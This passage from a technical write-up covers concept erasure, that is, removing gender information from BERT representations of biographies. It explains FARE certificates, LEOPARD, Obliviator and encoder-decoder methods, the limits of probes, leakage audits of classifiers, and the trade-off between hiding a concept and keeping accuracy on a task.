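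These guarantees bound the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a positive decision. The best possible adversary guesses whichever group is more likely to produce the vector it sees. If its balanced accuracy is A, the rate difference for any yes-or-no decision based on that vector is at most 2A − 1, because the decision could itself serve as a guess about the group. This limit is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions.

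Nobody can estimate this distance from a sample of ordinary vectors, because each person has a different vector and the best adversary is therefore always right on the sample. FARE avoids this problem by sorting people into k cells with a decision tree and giving everyone in a cell the same vector.

### The certificate step by step

Suppose that the tree has four cells, and that 10,000 women and 10,000 men who played no part in fitting it fall into them as follows:

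| Cell | Women | Men | Adversary's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | woman |
| 2 | 30% | 25% | woman |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | man |
| 4 | 10% | 15% | man |

The adversary correctly classifies 70% of the women and 40% of the men, so its balanced accuracy is 55% and the distance in the sample is 0.10.

The shares in the population may be slightly different. Jovanović and colleagues allow for this with confidence intervals, but a cruder calculation gives the same kind of certificate. An adversary has to pick a set of cells for which it guesses "woman", and there are $2^k$ such sets. With m people per group, Hoeffding's inequality says that for any one set, the true difference between the groups exceeds the observed one by more than t with probability at most $e^{-mt^2}$. Adding up these probabilities over all the sets and requiring the total to be at most 5% gives

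$$T^* = 0.10 + \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 20}{m}} = 0.10 + 0.024 = 0.124.$$

With 95% confidence, for any classifier trained on these vectors, the rates at which women and men receive any given decision differ by at most 12.4 percentage points.

The argument holds for labels with any number of classes. A later classifier can give two cells the same label, but it can't separate people within a cell. A reader who guesses gender from the label therefore makes one guess per cell, with a balanced accuracy of at most ½ + T\*/2, or 56.2%. The independence gap is at most 2T\*, and if gender is balanced, the label carries at most T\* bits about it. The classifiers constructed in earlier sections succeeded by dividing the space into their own cells, which is impossible here.

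The drawback is a coarse representation. A classifier that receives only four different vectors can predict at most four professions. More cells preserve more detail but weaken the certificate: with 200 cells and an unchanged number of people, the sampling-error term rises from 0.024 to 0.119. Jovanović and colleagues still obtained certificates well below 1 on several real datasets, and some were lower than the unfairness measured in tests of earlier methods. Their procedure also works within each task class, where it limits how much more someone who knows the true task label can learn from the vector.

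### Matching distributions instead of means

LEACE gives the two groups the same mean vector. A stronger method would give them the same distribution, which would make the erased vector independent of gender.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with an eraser called LEOPARD. It projects the vectors onto a subspace with r dimensions, chosen to make the groups as hard to distinguish as possible. To compare the groups, they use a similarity k that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

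$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E[k(w, w')] + \mathbb E[k(m, m')] - 2\,\mathbb E[k(w, m)],$$

where w and w′ are the erased vectors of two random women, and m and m′ those of two random men. If women's vectors resemble each other more than they resemble men's, the result is positive. With a Gaussian similarity, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the better of the two versions, they first equalise the means with a variant of LEACE and then minimise the MMD.

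*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the vector and functions of the concept. If only linear functions are allowed, HSIC is the squared size of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ that LEACE sets to zero. With Gaussian similarities, HSIC is zero only if the vector and concept are independent. For a concept with two values, HSIC is the squared MMD times a constant, so LEOPARD and Obliviator have the same goal but use different maps.

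Obliviator's map is a series of small neural networks. Each network lowers the HSIC between its output and gender while keeping the output dependent on the original vector and, in one version, on the profession labels. Between networks, Obliviator finds the functions of the output that covary most with this information and not at all with gender, and passes them to the next network.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserve information in a different way. They train an encoder h together with a decoder d that receives both the erased vector and the person's gender and has to rebuild the original vector:

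$$\mathbb E\,\lVert X - d(h(X), Z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h(X), Z).$$

The decoder already has the gender, so the encoder only needs to pass on everything else.

All three methods have results for BERT's vectors of the biographies. The probes are neural networks. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5% of the time.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
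| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The last three rows come from Simai and colleagues, who ran each method five times and kept the run with the best trade-off. They used a probe with five hidden layers and took the highest result of three attempts, so their test was probably harder to pass than the one Saillenfest and Lemberger used for LEOPARD.

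These papers prove something more modest. Both measures are zero exactly when the groups' distributions are identical, but training only makes a finite-sample estimate of them small. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Simai and colleagues prove that if the erased vector is independent of the concept and the decoder makes no errors, then no other representation independent of the concept keeps more information about the original vector. The theorem assumes independence rather than proving it, and they say that training may not reach the ideal conditions. The theorem also assumes that everything worth preserving is unrelated to the concept, but profession and gender are related.

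### What a failed probe shows

If a probe fails to predict gender, a different probe, or the same one trained differently, might still succeed. When Akbari and colleagues replaced Obliviator's series of steps with a single larger network, their neural probes did no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel still predicted the concept with about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had already been present in a form that was hard for the probes to learn.

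They therefore report the highest accuracy from ten attempts with two types of probe. Simai and colleagues tested their erased biographies with three further types, which predicted gender with accuracies of 55.6% for a smaller neural network, 54.3% for a support vector machine and 56.8% for a method that copies the labels of the most similar vectors. These results make an easily exploitable pattern less likely, but even a hundred failed probes would not put an upper bound on the mutual information.

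A low HSIC doesn't bound the mutual information either. Simai and colleagues show this by shrinking all the vectors towards zero. A Gaussian similarity of fixed width then rates every pair of vectors as almost identical, so HSIC approaches zero. But scaling the vectors back up reverses the shrinking, so the mutual information stays the same. Both they and Akbari and colleagues normalise the vectors to prevent this, but HSIC can still miss a pattern much finer than the width of the similarity, like the alternating points on a line in the earlier example.

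Direct tests of independence can reject independence but never confirm it. Simai and colleagues ran such tests on two sets of tweets from which they had erased the writer's dialect. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of the 20 tests on either dataset detected any remaining dependence. With 5,000 tweets per test, 13 of 20 detected it on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other.

An adversary who knows how the eraser works can also do better than one who doesn't. In an experiment on toxic prompts, Simai and colleagues tested a method that matches both the means and the covariances of two groups. New probes identified toxic prompts from the edited vectors 71.3% of the time, down from 86.8% before the edit. But the method applies an invertible affine map, and undoing that map raised the figure to 84.9%.

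### Auditing one classifier

If the downstream classifier is fixed, measuring its leakage requires no probe at all. The classifier sorts people into K groups by label, so it acts like FARE's encoder with K cells. An auditor takes people who played no part in training the eraser or the classifier, and counts how many women and men receive each label. The best reader guesses, for each label, the gender that receives it more often, and its balanced accuracy is

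$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\mathrm{GAP}.$$

Saillenfest and Lemberger came close to such an audit. They trained neural networks to predict all 28 professions and measured the independence gap, which was 0.57 on the original vectors and 0.29 after LEOPARD reduced them to 50 dimensions. Someone who saw only the predicted profession could therefore reach a balanced accuracy of 64% before erasure and 57% after.

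The second figure is surprising because a neural probe given the whole erased vector was right only 54.1% of the time. The two figures use different scales, but with slightly more men than women in the data, the reader's ordinary accuracy must be between 54% and 60%. The reader therefore probably predicted gender more accurately from the predicted profession than the probe did from the whole vector, even though the network had computed the profession from that same vector.

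Obliviator's results support the same conclusion. Akbari and colleagues report that the average difference per profession fell from 0.0204 to 0.0147. Summed over the 28 professions, the gap fell from 0.57 to 0.41. With a gap of 0.41, a reader can guess gender from the predicted profession with 60% balanced accuracy and at least 57% ordinary accuracy. Either the erasure was incomplete when they measured this, or their probes missed information that a profession classifier used. Simai and colleagues do not report this figure for the biographies.

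The step-by-step certificate works for a fixed classifier too, with labels in place of the tree's cells. Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 100,000 test biographies, so the sampling-error term for 28 labels is about 0.021. For a single classifier with a gap of 0.29, an auditor could state with 95% confidence that no reader of its labels, whether log-linear or a neural network, has a balanced accuracy above 58.3% in the same population. The certificate doesn't cover readers of the classifier's exact probabilities, because these can differ for every person, leaving no repeated values to count.

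A full audit would report four quantities:

| Quantity | How the auditor obtains it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and $I(\hat Y; Z)$ for the task classifier | Count its labels by gender | A limit on every reader of those labels, at a stated confidence |
| $I(Y; Z)$ | Count the true professions by gender | What a correct list of professions would reveal |
| $I(\hat Y; Z \mid Y)$ | Count the labels by gender within each true profession | What the label adds for a reader who knows the true profession |
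| Leakage of a constructed classifier with K classes | Train a classifier and reader together to predict gender, then count the labels on new people | A lower bound on the worst K-class classifier |

Information computed from counts is slightly too high on average, because chance differences between women and men are counted as leakage. With 100,000 people and 28 labels, the excess is about 0.0002 bits. When leakage is measured within professions, the excess is up to about 0.005 bits, because the same people are spread over far more cells.

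The last row of the table concerns someone who controls the training, as Ravfogel and colleagues did in their multiclass experiment. An auditor should use as many classes as the real system has and run the joint training from several starting points. High leakage proves that the vectors are unsafe to give to an adversary, but a better adversary might succeed even where the audit finds little leakage. The audit also no longer applies once somebody retrains the classifier.

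### What independence costs

Even a perfect eraser can't hide gender completely and preserve everything about profession if the two are associated. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(h(X); Y) \le I(h(X); Y, Z) = I(h(X); Z) + I(h(X); Y \mid Z) \le I(h(X); Z) + H(Y \mid Z).$$

Since $H(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y; Z)$, rearranging leaves

$$H(Y \mid h(X)) \ge I(Y; Z) - I(h(X); Z).$$

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about profession that remains given the erased vector. It is at least the information that profession and gender share, minus the information the vector still carries about gender. Each bit by which this uncertainty falls below the shared information therefore requires at least one bit of leakage about gender.

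For the nurses and surgeons, an eraser that makes the vector independent of gender therefore removes at least 0.53 bits of the 1 bit of information about profession.

The earlier limit on accuracy for nurses and surgeons also extends to any number of professions. Within each group, the classifier's error rate is at least the distance between the frequencies of the predicted and true professions. With equally many women and men, it follows that

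$$\text{error} \ge \tfrac14\,\big(\mathrm{GAP}_{\text{true}} - \mathrm{GAP}_{\text{predicted}}\big).$$

A classifier whose labels for the nurses and surgeons are independent of gender has an error rate of at least 40%. Saillenfest and Lemberger credit Zhao and Gordon (2022) with demonstrating this kind of trade-off.

Akbari and colleagues varied the strength of the association in an experiment with tweets. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the concept was whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. They changed the share of happy tweets in African-American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite proportions. Then they ran Obliviator until a probe could identify the dialect only 55% of the time:

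| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered task performance by less than one percentage point when there was no association, and by almost 15 points when the association was strongest. The association came from how Akbari and colleagues sampled the tweets. An eraser can therefore destroy task information because of a correlation in its fitting data that may not exist where people use the classifier.

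In the best case, erasure removes only the information that the task and the concept share. Simai and colleagues simulated three independent quantities and tied the concept to the first of them with varying strength. At every strength, a neural probe for the concept performed at chance after erasure. The other two quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable from the erased vector, while the first became gradually harder to recover as its link to the concept grew stronger.

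On the biographies, profession accuracy was 56% after erasure with the version of Obliviator that doesn't use profession labels and 74% with the encoder–decoder method, at roughly the same gender accuracy. If both hide gender equally well, most of Obliviator's loss comes from the choice of eraser rather than from the association between gender and profession in the data. But similar probe results don't guarantee similar leakage, and some of the 74% may depend on gender information that the probes missed. An audit of the predicted professions could check this.

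Accuracy beyond what independence from gender allows requires some dependence on gender. One can limit the leakage in bits, or allow the information about gender that the true profession already implies and remove only the rest, as task-conditional LEACE does for linear probes.
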